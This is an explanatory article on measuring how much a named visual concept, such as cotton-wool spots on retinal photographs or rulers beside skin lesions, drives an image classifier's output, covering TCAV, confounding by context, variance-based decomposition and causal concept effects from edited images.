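# Measuring how much a visual concept drives an image classifier's decision while holding its context fixed

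## Concepts, classifiers and the context around them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a trained neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a class for it, such as "zebra" or "melanoma". One medical use is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes and that can lead to blindness. From a photograph of the back of the eye, the classifier outputs "healthy" or "diseased", or a severity grade from 0 to 4. Suppose it outputs "diseased" for a photograph that shows a few cotton-wool spots, which are pale, fluffy patches on the retina that doctors treat as a sign of the disease. The spots may not have driven that output, because the photograph probably shows bleeding too. Cotton-wool spots rarely occur without bleeding, as Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented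 Concept Activation Vector*. A classifier that responded only to blood would therefore output "diseased" for nearly every photograph with cotton-wool spots, and nobody could tell from those outputs that the spots played no part.

The overlap can be almost total. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, list the lesions in several public collections of retinal photographs. In one Indian collection of 81 images, 80 contain haemorrhages and 40 contain soft exudates, also called cotton-wool spots, so at least 39 of those 40 also contain haemorrhages. When two things vary together like this, an observer can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other, a problem statisticians call confounding.

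Human graders can name the lesions behind a retinopathy grade. According to *HierarchiRetina* (2026), they typically decide whether there is any retinopathy, then look for the lesions that define the grade, then assign a severity. Most deep networks go straight from the image to the grade without listing the lesions, so researchers need specific methods to measure how much one visual property drives the output, separately from whatever accompanies it.

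### From pixels to a score

An image enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network transforms this list in stages called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function $f$, for instance one that turns every negative value into zero:

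$$a^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

The outputs $a^{(l)}$ are the activations of layer $l$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ until the final outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The retinal classifier of Hassanpour and colleagues has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by three layers like the one in the equation. The second-to-last layer represents the whole photograph with 64 activations.

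The last layer yields one number per class, the logit $z_k$. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the classifier's score for class $k$, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The choice matters because the same change in logits can change the probability a lot or very little, depending on the starting logits. With two classes, increasing one class's logit lead over the other from 0 to 1 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing the lead from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. A class's probability can also fall while its own logit stays the same, if another class's logit rises. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use logits and write the classifier as a function that maps an image $x$ to a vector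 of logits $z(x)$.

A concept is a visual property or object that people can name, such as stripes, a tumour, blond hair or a cotton-wool spot. It need not be one of the classifier's classes or be labelled in the training data. The context is everything else in the image, so it depends on which concept is being tested. In a test of cotton-wool spots, the context includes haemorrhages, blood vessels, lighting and the make of camera, but haemorrhages could instead be the concept, with the spots as part of the context. The background can also be the concept. Wang and Lu test the effect of background using Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the kind of bird usually matches a background of land or water, so the bird has to stay fixed.

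### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a widely used way to measure a classifier's sensitivity to a concept. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it, and users define a concept by supplying pictures of it.

The analyst begins with two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one, usually random, that does not. The sets can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. Storås and Sundgaard, who applied TCAV to a retinopathy network, used 45 photographs with a given lesion and 45 without it. They also balanced the other lesions between the two sets, which was sensible because lesions often occur together.

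The analyst then picks a layer $l$ and splits the network in two at that layer. In the notation of *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), $g_l$ maps an image to the activations of layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ maps those activations to the score for class $k$. Each image in the two sets becomes a point in the space of activations. A linear classifier, which is a separate, much simpler model, finds the flat boundary that best divides the concept points from the rest. The boundary seldom divides them perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues report that these classifiers are usually 80–95% accurate. The concept activation vector $v_{C,l}$ is the vector perpendicular to the boundary that points toward the concept's side.

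Now the analyst turns to images of the class under study, say photographs of diseased retinas. For each one, the directional derivative gives the rate at which the class logit changes as the activations move along the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\left(g_l(x) + \epsilon v_{C,l}\right) - h_{l,k}\left(g_l(x)\right)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\left(g_l(x)\right) \cdot v_{C,l}$$

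Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, give the geometric reading, in which the analyst nudges the image's activations slightly "towards" the concept and observes how the class score changes. The gradient, $\nabla h$, is the list of rates at which the logit changes with each activation. For example, in a layer with two activations and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), a photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a derivative of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the "diseased" logit. For a photograph with gradient (1, −1), the derivative is 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers the logit.

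The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images $X_k$ for which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

If the derivative is positive for 40 out of 50 diseased retinas, the score is 0.8.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even sets with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The average over several runs is also a steadier score, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) calls the multi-run TCAV score.

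Storås and Sundgaard ran the test with 20 different negative sets per lesion, on 50 photographs of each grade. For grade 1 the top concept was microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels, which should be the only abnormality at that grade under the diagnostic criteria. For grade 4 it was the growth of new vessels, which under the criteria occurs only at grade 4. For grade 2 it was, unexpectedly, a vessel abnormality that doctors associate mainly with grade 3, but the researchers checked the data and found it in several grade 2 photographs. The rankings fit medical knowledge well, though a network that responded to something that regularly appears alongside these lesions might have produced similar rankings.

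A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept nearly always raises the class score, and a score near 0 means it nearly always lowers it. A score around 0.5 means the effect has no consistent direction. The score measures only how often the derivative is positive, so it doesn't reflect the size of the effect. Suppose one concept has a derivative of 0.001 on all 50 images, while another has a derivative of 5 on 45 images and −0.01 on the remaining five. The weak concept scores 1.0 and the strong one 0.9. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, note that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for the golf ball class even if one of them contributes far more to the prediction.

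Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the score depends only on the sign of each derivative and that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. The score is also discontinuous at zero, as *α-TCAV* (2026) notes, so a negligible change in a derivative near zero can change whether an image is counted. Janik and Sankaran found directions along which the derivative was positive for every image in a class. These directions all receive the maximum score, so the score cannot rank them, and Janik and Sankaran turned to a statistic that uses the derivatives' magnitudes.

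Even a version that included the derivative's size would not measure how far the "diseased" logit would move if a whole cotton-wool spot appeared on a healthy retina. The derivative describes an infinitesimal step inside the network, starting from images that mostly belong to the class already. In a non-linear network, the slope at one point does not determine the effect of a larger change.

### Presence, representation and reliance

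Saying that a concept is "in" a classifier's decision can mean several things. *Presence* means that the picture shows the concept, such as a cotton-wool spot, regardless of which network processes it. *Representation* means that the network's activations carry information about the concept. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the concept from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, they call the concept decodable at that layer.

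*Reliance* concerns the output: would the score change if the concept changed and the context stayed the same? Wang and Lu put it as a difference between two logits,

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c\left(x^{\backslash q}\right)$$

where $c$ is the class that the network predicts for the original image, $q$ is the visual cue, and $x^{\backslash q}$ is a matched image without the cue and with the rest of the scene preserved as far as possible. A positive value means that the classifier relies on the cue for that prediction. The predicted class may well stay the same, since a cue can add a good deal to a logit that would have been the highest anyway.

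A network can easily represent a concept without relying on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial microscope lens into skin photographs. They trained one network on data without the lens and another on data in which 40% of the melanoma images had it, which made the lens a useful cue for melanoma. They then ran both networks on the same test images and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the lens accounted for. The lens showed up in the early layers of both networks, as one would expect of something plainly visible in the pixels. In the network trained without the lens, its share of the variation faded out a few layers before the logits, while in the other its share stayed large to the end. A probe on an early layer could therefore have found the lens in either network, even though the network trained without it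 cannot have learned it as a sign of melanoma. An unfamiliar object might still shift that network's score by accident. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) similarly report that visual patterns that served one model as a misleading cue remained separable inside a model trained without that bias.

The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This type of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly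 on the same tokens, but replacing them could change the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held across 20 image pairs. This study of one network on toy images cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a probe's accuracy should not be treated as a measure of reliance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that decodable information may play no part in producing the behaviour, and that the usual remedy is to remove or change the information and see whether later computations change as expected. TCAV does this in part. Its linear separator tests whether the concept is represented, and its derivative tests whether the classifier relies on it, though only for a tiny step along the direction the separator found. If the concept images share something besides the concept, that direction may reflect the other shared feature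 too.

To measure reliance more directly, a researcher changes the concept, keeps the context as fixed as possible and compares the classifier's scores. There are four main ways to make the change. Pasting inserts the concept into an image that lacks it, as when Hassanpour and colleagues added cotton-wool spots to photographs of healthy retinas. Hiding covers or fills in a concept that is already there, and *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses this idea to explain black-box models. Generating uses a generative model to redraw the image as it would look if only the concept were different. Erasing leaves the image unchanged and alters the network's activations so that a chosen kind of predictor can no longer predict the concept from them.

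## How context distorts a concept score

The simplest way to estimate a concept's influence is to average the classifier's score over unedited images that have the concept and subtract the average over those that lack it. This observed difference can be large even when the concept has no influence. Suppose a retinal network responds only to bleeding, with a "diseased" logit of 3 for photographs that show bleeding and 0 for those that don't. If 90% of the photographs with cotton-wool spots show bleeding, against 30% of those without spots, the average logits are 2.7 and 0.9. The observed difference for cotton-wool spots is then 1.8, all of it due to bleeding.

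TCAV uses derivatives along a concept vector instead of average scores, but context can get into the vector. Take the simplest kind of concept vector, the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the other images. If the concept shifts a layer's activations by $d_C$, some part of the context shifts them by $d_Z$, and everything else is balanced, the vector is

$$v_C = d_C + (p_1 - p_0)\, d_Z$$

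where $p_1$ is the share of concept images that contain this part of the context and $p_0$ is the share of the other images that do. With shares of 80% and 20%, the vector is $d_C + 0.6\,d_Z$. If the network ignores the concept, a small step along $d_C$ leaves the class score unchanged, but a step along $v_C$ still changes it through $d_Z$. Because TCAV counts only the sign of the change, a concept with no influence at all could score 1.0. The context in this formula may be the background of the example images, the class itself or another concept.

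### Backgrounds in the example images

Most photographs of foxes show them on grass or snow. If the comparison images show kitchens and streets, a linear classifier can separate the two sets partly by the vegetation, and the vector labelled "fox" will then partly represent vegetation.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested how common this is. They used Net2Vec, a relative of TCAV that applies one linear classifier at every position of a layer's activation map to locate the concept in the image. They also fitted a separate vector to each image and averaged these local vectors. They tested seven networks (three convolutional classifiers, two transformer classifiers and two object detectors) on 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, two datasets in which objects are outlined.

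The researchers used the outlines to cut out each object and put it on a new background. The backgrounds were real scenes from the Places collection, patchworks of eight scene fragments, and scenes from a text-to-image generator. To avoid backgrounds that already contained the object, they dropped those for which another classifier ranked the object's class among its top five predictions. They then measured how closely the region marked by the concept vector matched the region inside the object's true outline, dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

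With Net2Vec vectors from the original photographs, this overlap for "cow" was 19.1% lower on indoor backgrounds than on arbitrary ones, while for "cat" it was 8.4% higher. We would expect this if the vectors had encoded pastures along with cows and living rooms along with cats. The overlap for "boat" fell by 37.9% on engine-room backgrounds, but most concepts scored poorly there, possibly because the busy texture makes any object hard to outline. The paper also warns about wild animals on roads, but the drops it reports for them are small, such as 0.9% for "red fox" with Net2Vec and 2.4% with the averaged local vectors.

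Schwalbe and colleagues trained new vectors on the randomised backgrounds, and these pointed in clearly different directions from the originals. They also located objects better on unfamiliar backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One new background per example image was enough, so the precaution takes little extra work. Any weakness that remains after this training may come from the network's own representation, which better example images cannot fix. The study measured how well the vectors locate objects, so it does not show how much a TCAV score would change.

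Image collections differ in more than their backgrounds. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with concept images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for the class "corn field" with Pascal, but not with ADE20k. For 60 of 123 neurons, the labels given by a method that labels individual neurons were very different between the two datasets, and one changed from "pool table" to "horse".

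The concept vectors also differed greatly between the two datasets. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors separated their own concept images well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the mix of images in each dataset, but they did not isolate the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They advised using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

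Later work found that the comparison images matter too. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for medical concepts in a melanoma classifier, using images labelled "absent" as the negatives. The vectors for regular and irregular blood-vessel structures should be opposites, but they were more similar to each other than to most other concept vectors. This similarity disappeared when the negatives were random images, probably because the two vectors no longer shared a comparison set. However, the vectors built with random negatives separated the medical concepts poorly.

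### Concepts that accompany the class

In ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 skin photographs, rulers appear more often beside melanomas than beside other lesions. A network trained on such photographs might learn to treat the ruler itself as a sign of melanoma. This would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. If the network instead judged only the lesion, photographs with rulers would still have higher melanoma scores on average, so the observed difference is positive in both cases. A ruler vector can also be misleading, because images with and without rulers differ in their lesions.

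Rane and colleagues showed this with their artificial microscope lens. They tested the network trained without the lens on nine sets of images, in which 10% to 90% of the melanoma images had the lens. Across these sets, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, while the network stayed the same. The lens's importance, as measured by a linear probe, rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total across all artifacts and diagnoses. TCAV's scores for the lens also stayed high.

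A method designed to keep signals unrelated to the concept out of the vector did not solve the problem. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Navigating Neural Space* that linear classifiers pick up such signals whenever they help to separate the two sets of images. They proposed pattern-based vectors, which model how the activations vary with the concept label instead of looking for the best boundary. For a concept that is either present or absent, Rane and colleagues computed this vector as the difference between means, so the formula above applies to it directly. It also produced false alarms in their lens test.

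The formula also suggests making $p_1$ and $p_0$ equal as a remedy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the example images from one class, so that the vector doesn't mix the confounder with the features that define the class. For rulers, this means comparing melanomas photographed with and without a ruler. This works only if the class contains enough images of both kinds, and it doesn't correct for other things that accompany rulers within the class, such as a particular clinic's camera.

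### Concepts that accompany each other

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors for such concepts point in similar directions. If a network relied on beards but not neckties, TCAV could therefore still give neckties a high score.

Nicolson and colleagues produced this error deliberately with computer-drawn shapes. In one version of their dataset, every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. They trained a network on it and examined the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Red still had a high TCAV score, as did stripes and triangle. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using red. In another version, red and triangle appeared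 only together, and their vectors were almost the same.

The network may also fail to learn the two concepts separately. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied networks trained to predict named concepts, which a second model can then use to predict the class. In one example, they erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, and the network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. They also trained networks on rendered scenes in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together. On new scenes where the shapes appeared independently, the networks recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with only 43.1%. The networks had apparently learned to use the torus to predict both labels. An ordinary test set would have hidden this failure because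 it has the same correlations as the training data.

Heidemann and colleagues gave more weight in training to images with only one of the two shapes, which raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. Erogullari and colleagues instead adjusted the concept vectors without changing the network, adding a penalty for pairs that are not perpendicular. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated their concepts nearly as well as before. But many pairs of vectors are perpendicular, so making the "beard" and "necktie" vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that either one matches what happens in the network when a necktie appears alone.

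### Adjusting for measured concepts

Statisticians have a standard remedy for confounding that leaves the images as they are, which is to compare like with like. In the retinal example, the analyst would compare photographs with and without spots among those that show bleeding, do the same among those that don't, and average the two differences. If $s$ is the score, $c$ records whether the concept is present and $z$ describes the context, the adjusted difference is

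$$\sum_z P(z)\left(E[s \mid c=1, z] - E[s \mid c=0, z]\right)$$

Every photograph with bleeding has a logit of 3 and every other photograph has a logit of 0, so both differences and their average are zero, and the false effect of 1.8 disappears. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) gives the backdoor criterion, the condition under which such an adjustment yields the causal effect. The measured variables must block every path that creates a non-causal association between the concept and the score, and the analyst should not adjust for consequences of the concept.

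With many concepts, the subgroups become too small to use. Thirty concepts, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways, so in practice analysts use regression. ICON decomposition, published by Rane and colleagues in August 2026, applies this idea to a network's layers. It splits the variance of a layer's activations (how much they differ from image to image) into a share for each concept, a share for the class label and an unexplained remainder.

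The method begins with two tables that have one row per image. One, $H$, holds the layer's activations, and the other, $C'$, holds the concept labels and the class label. A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of activations and a weighted mix of labels that vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathrm{Cov}(H\alpha,\ C'\beta), \qquad \|\alpha\| = \|\beta\| = 1$$

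The algorithm subtracts this pair of mixes from the tables and looks for the next, until a new pair adds almost nothing. It then divides the explained variance of each pair among the labels. The label with the largest weight enters a regression first, and each later label receives credit only for what it adds. Suppose sex alone explains 30% of the variance in one mix, body mass index alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 31%. Sex then receives 30% and body mass index 1%. Over all the pairs, the shares and the unexplained part $\sigma_l^2$ add up to one:

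$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma_l^2 = 1$$

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small artificial images generated by a program whose causal structure they had set, so they could compute each concept's true importance by changing it in the program. Of the 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images. Across 90 networks, ICON typically misplaced 34% of the importance in one hidden layer and 22% in the next. These errors are considerable, but the best of seven other methods misplaced 52% and 39%. At the final logit, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance that ICON gave them grew at most 1.2-fold.

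In the microscope-lens test, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on all nine sets of images. ICON also detected the lens when a network had learned to use it. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, the lens's share of the importance at the logits rose from about zero to 43%.

The researchers then tested ICON on brain scans, where nobody knew the right answer. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. This supports ICON's result well because the check does not depend on ICON's assumptions.

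Even so, ICON does not measure how far the score would move if the concept appeared, because a share of variance depends partly on how common the concept is. A cue that adds 5 to the logit produces about 25 times as much variance when half the images have it as when 1% do. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the variance they share to the stronger one. This rule is a convention, since no calculation can uniquely divide shared variance. It reduces false alarms but may miss a real, weaker influence.

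### Where adjustment fails

An analyst can adjust only for what someone has measured. *Bridge* (2026), a paper on making vision models work in unfamiliar settings, lists background, lighting, texture and context among the confounders in visual recognition and notes that some may be unobserved or hard to measure. In the retinal example, an analyst with no labels for bleeding would still get the false effect of 1.8, however many other lesions the dataset recorded. A large unexplained share in ICON may be a sign that concepts are missing. In the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, even with nine artifacts and nine diagnoses in the analysis. But an analyst cannot tell from the share which concept is missing, or whether the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot detect.

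Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tried to remove the influence of unobserved variables with a two-stage regression from the instrumental-variable literature. Such methods generally need a variable that affects the outcome only through the concept, a condition that usually cannot be confirmed from the data alone.

Measurement can't separate a concept's effect from its context's when the two never occur apart. In the Indian collection of retinal photographs that Storås and Sundgaard describe, only one image is free of haemorrhages, so it's impossible to compare images with and without cotton-wool spots when there is no bleeding. Heidemann and colleagues had the same problem with German traffic signs, where the octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear only on the same type of sign. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs of concepts had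 the images needed to compare accuracy when the two concepts occurred together and when they occurred apart. Rane and colleagues could not build a balanced test of employment status in their study of brain age, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

A regression can estimate the score for a combination of features missing from the data, but only by extrapolating from the combinations that are present, usually on the assumption that the features' effects are additive. A researcher can instead paste a cotton-wool spot onto a photograph of a retina without bleeding and run the classifier on the edited image to get the score. The edit doesn't change the camera, the lighting or any other unlabelled feature of the photograph, so the researcher doesn't have to measure them.

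## The effect of a concept when its context is held fixed

When an analyst pastes a cotton-wool spot onto a photograph of a retina, any difference between the classifier's scores for the original and edited versions comes from the edit. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such comparisons estimate and named it the Causal Concept Effect. Medical statisticians know it as the average treatment effect, the average difference a drug makes to patients. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies it outside classification, averaging over pairs of original and edited images to study why models that describe pictures mention objects that aren't there.

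### Concepts as causes of an image

Goyal and colleagues treat a photograph as the product of many causes, such as the objects in the scene, the background, the lighting and the camera. They write this as two equations:

$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I)$$

Each $C$ is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The function $h$ determines which concepts occur together, and $g$ generates the image $I$ from them. The two $\epsilon$ terms represent random variation. The classifier $f$ receives only the image, so a concept can affect the score only through the pixels. Confounding comes from $h$, for example because streets with cars also tend to have bicycles.

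To find the effect of $C_0$, the analyst sets it by hand and leaves the other concepts and $g$ as they were. The notation for this is $do(C_0 = 1)$ or $do(C_0 = 0)$, and the Causal Concept Effect is the difference between the average scores in the two cases:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = E_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\right] - E_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\right]$$

The *do* matters because setting a variable is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as overriding a variable's usual causes without interfering with the processes that govern the other variables. In its example, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the days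 when she doesn't. If a coin toss decided whether she ate one, she would get a migraine on 26% of days either way, because eating a banana would no longer be a sign of the deficiency.

The observed difference has the same form without the *do*:

$$E\left[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1\right] - E\left[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0\right]$$

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a bicycle classifier gives every street photograph a score of 0.1, plus 0.1 if there is a car and 0.6 if there is a bicycle. The concept under test is the car. Bicycles appear in 90% of the photographs with cars and 10% of those without, so the average scores are

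$$0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

and the observed difference is 0.58. Now suppose an editor makes two versions of every photograph, one with a car and one without, and leaves the bicycles alone. If half of the original photographs had cars, then half of them have bicycles, and this share is the same in both versions. The averages are 0.50 and 0.40, so the concept effect is 0.10. The other 0.48 of the observed difference is due to the bicycles.

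The two quantities agree when the concept is unrelated to everything else that affects the score. If bicycles were equally common in photographs with and without cars, the observed difference would also be 0.10. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses this to compute an "interventional effect" as the observed difference on a balanced test set, without editing any images. With ordinary photographs, though, researchers can balance only the features they have labelled.

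### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues compared these measures on pictures simple enough for them to calculate the concept's true effect. Each picture contains one bar, which is horizontal or vertical (the class) and red or green (the concept). Because a program draws the pictures, the researchers could redraw any bar in the other colour with its position and width unchanged, run the classifier on both versions and average the differences in its outputs. For ordinary photographs, which they could not redraw this way, they estimated the effect with a generative model.

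They made several versions of the dataset with different links between colour and orientation, and trained a small network on each:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True concept effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

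At the 60/40 split the network ignored colour, but both of the other measures suggested that colour mattered. The observed difference of 0.21 is close to the 0.20 that a network would produce if it used only orientation and judged it perfectly. This is because, with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green bars.

At the 99/1 split, recolouring a bar changed the network's probability for "horizontal" by 0.58 on average, where the maximum is 1. Colour alone was enough to classify about 99% of the training images correctly, so training did little to make the network learn orientation. A concept that is correlated with the class may therefore also drive the decision. An analyst who dismissed every such concept as confounded would be right about the first network but would miss the large effect of colour on this one.

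The strength of the correlation does not by itself determine whether a network uses colour. In a separate run with a 90/10 split, colour had no effect on the network's predictions, even though TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. The networks began to use colour somewhere between 90/10 and 98/2, at a point that probably depends on the network and the amount of training data. Goyal and colleagues say that the 90/10 network learned to ignore colour "with enough training data". When they coloured handwritten digits in a similar way, the link between colour and digit affected a 100-layer network more than it affected a much simpler one.

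### Deciding what stays fixed

The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others keep their values. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving game in which exactly one of the labels "left", "right" and "straight" applies at any moment, so no one can switch "left" on while keeping "straight" on.

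One solution is to treat the labels as values of a single concept and compare two of them, $do(C_0 = a)$ with $do(C_0 = b)$. The bars experiment does this, since a bar that stops being red becomes green. The measured effect then depends on the alternative, so red compared with green may give a different result from red compared with blue. For a concept with $N$ values, Goyal and colleagues propose averaging over the alternatives to a base value. Their printed formula adds up $N-1$ terms but divides by $N$, so it would give a nonzero effect even for a classifier whose score never changed. Dividing by $N-1$ corrects this.

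A different problem arises when one concept influences another. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change one or more features in celebrity photographs, which a classifier labelled as attractive or not. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled "not attractive", adding only makeup would change the label with a probability of 0.353. Makeup can also change how the eyebrows and nose look, and the probability rose to 0.410 when the researchers included those changes.

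Both figures are correct. The first measures the direct effect of makeup, and the second measures the total effect, which also includes the effects of anything else that changes as a result of the makeup. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, favour the total effect and argue that a counterfactual image should include any other features that the change would affect. The total effect makes sense for predicting what would happen if a person put on makeup, but an analyst who wants to know whether the classifier responds to makeup itself needs the direct effect.

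In one photograph, ageing a woman's face affected the label only when her hair colour and glasses could change too. A second classifier had labelled her "young", and the label stayed the same when Bjøru and colleagues made her face older without changing her hair colour or adding glasses. It changed to "old" if she also had grey hair or glasses. The probability that ageing would change the label was zero with those features fixed and 0.121 when they could change with age.

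The hardest case is a concept such as "male" in a classifier that recognises doctors. Goyal and colleagues describe the ideal edit as replacing every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. This doesn't settle whether hair length, beards, makeup, height and build should change too. If they all change, the measured effect includes the classifier's response to long hair, but if none do, it's hard to say what would be left of "male" to change.

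Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the problem is conceptual and that better editing tools would not solve it. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one can switch sex while every other mechanism continues as before. The paper argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to belong to that social category. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that asking what would have happened otherwise requires first deciding which facts to keep fixed, and that for race or gender there may be no coherent way to do so.

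This continues an older dispute, which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarises. Some statisticians refuse to call race or gender a cause because no experimenter can assign it to a person. Followers of the computer scientist Judea Pearl reply that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. This reply addresses the practical objection, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubt that race or gender is a separate thing that could be changed.

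With image classifiers, an analyst can reasonably avoid the dispute by measuring the effects of individual features. The same paper mentions a view of race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of many distinct features, and an image editor can change such features one at a time. A classifier receives only pixels, so adding a beard or lengthening the hair has a definite effect on its score, whatever one thinks about the nature of sex. The analyst can report the effect of each named edit without claiming to have measured the effect of "male".

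### The amount of a concept and the starting score

Many concepts come in degrees. A retina may have one cotton-wool spot or twenty, and readers can't tell from a single figure for "present" against "absent" which amounts the analyst compared. Parafita and Vitrià instead vary the amount of a feature in one image and plot the classifier's logit at each value. They did this for a computer-generated picture of an object in a room, which a classifier had assigned to the wrong one of two types. The floor's hue lay between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing it to between 0.6 and 0.9 would have corrected the error, and changing any other single feature did not effectively correct it. An analyst who compared the original with only one other hue could have missed this.

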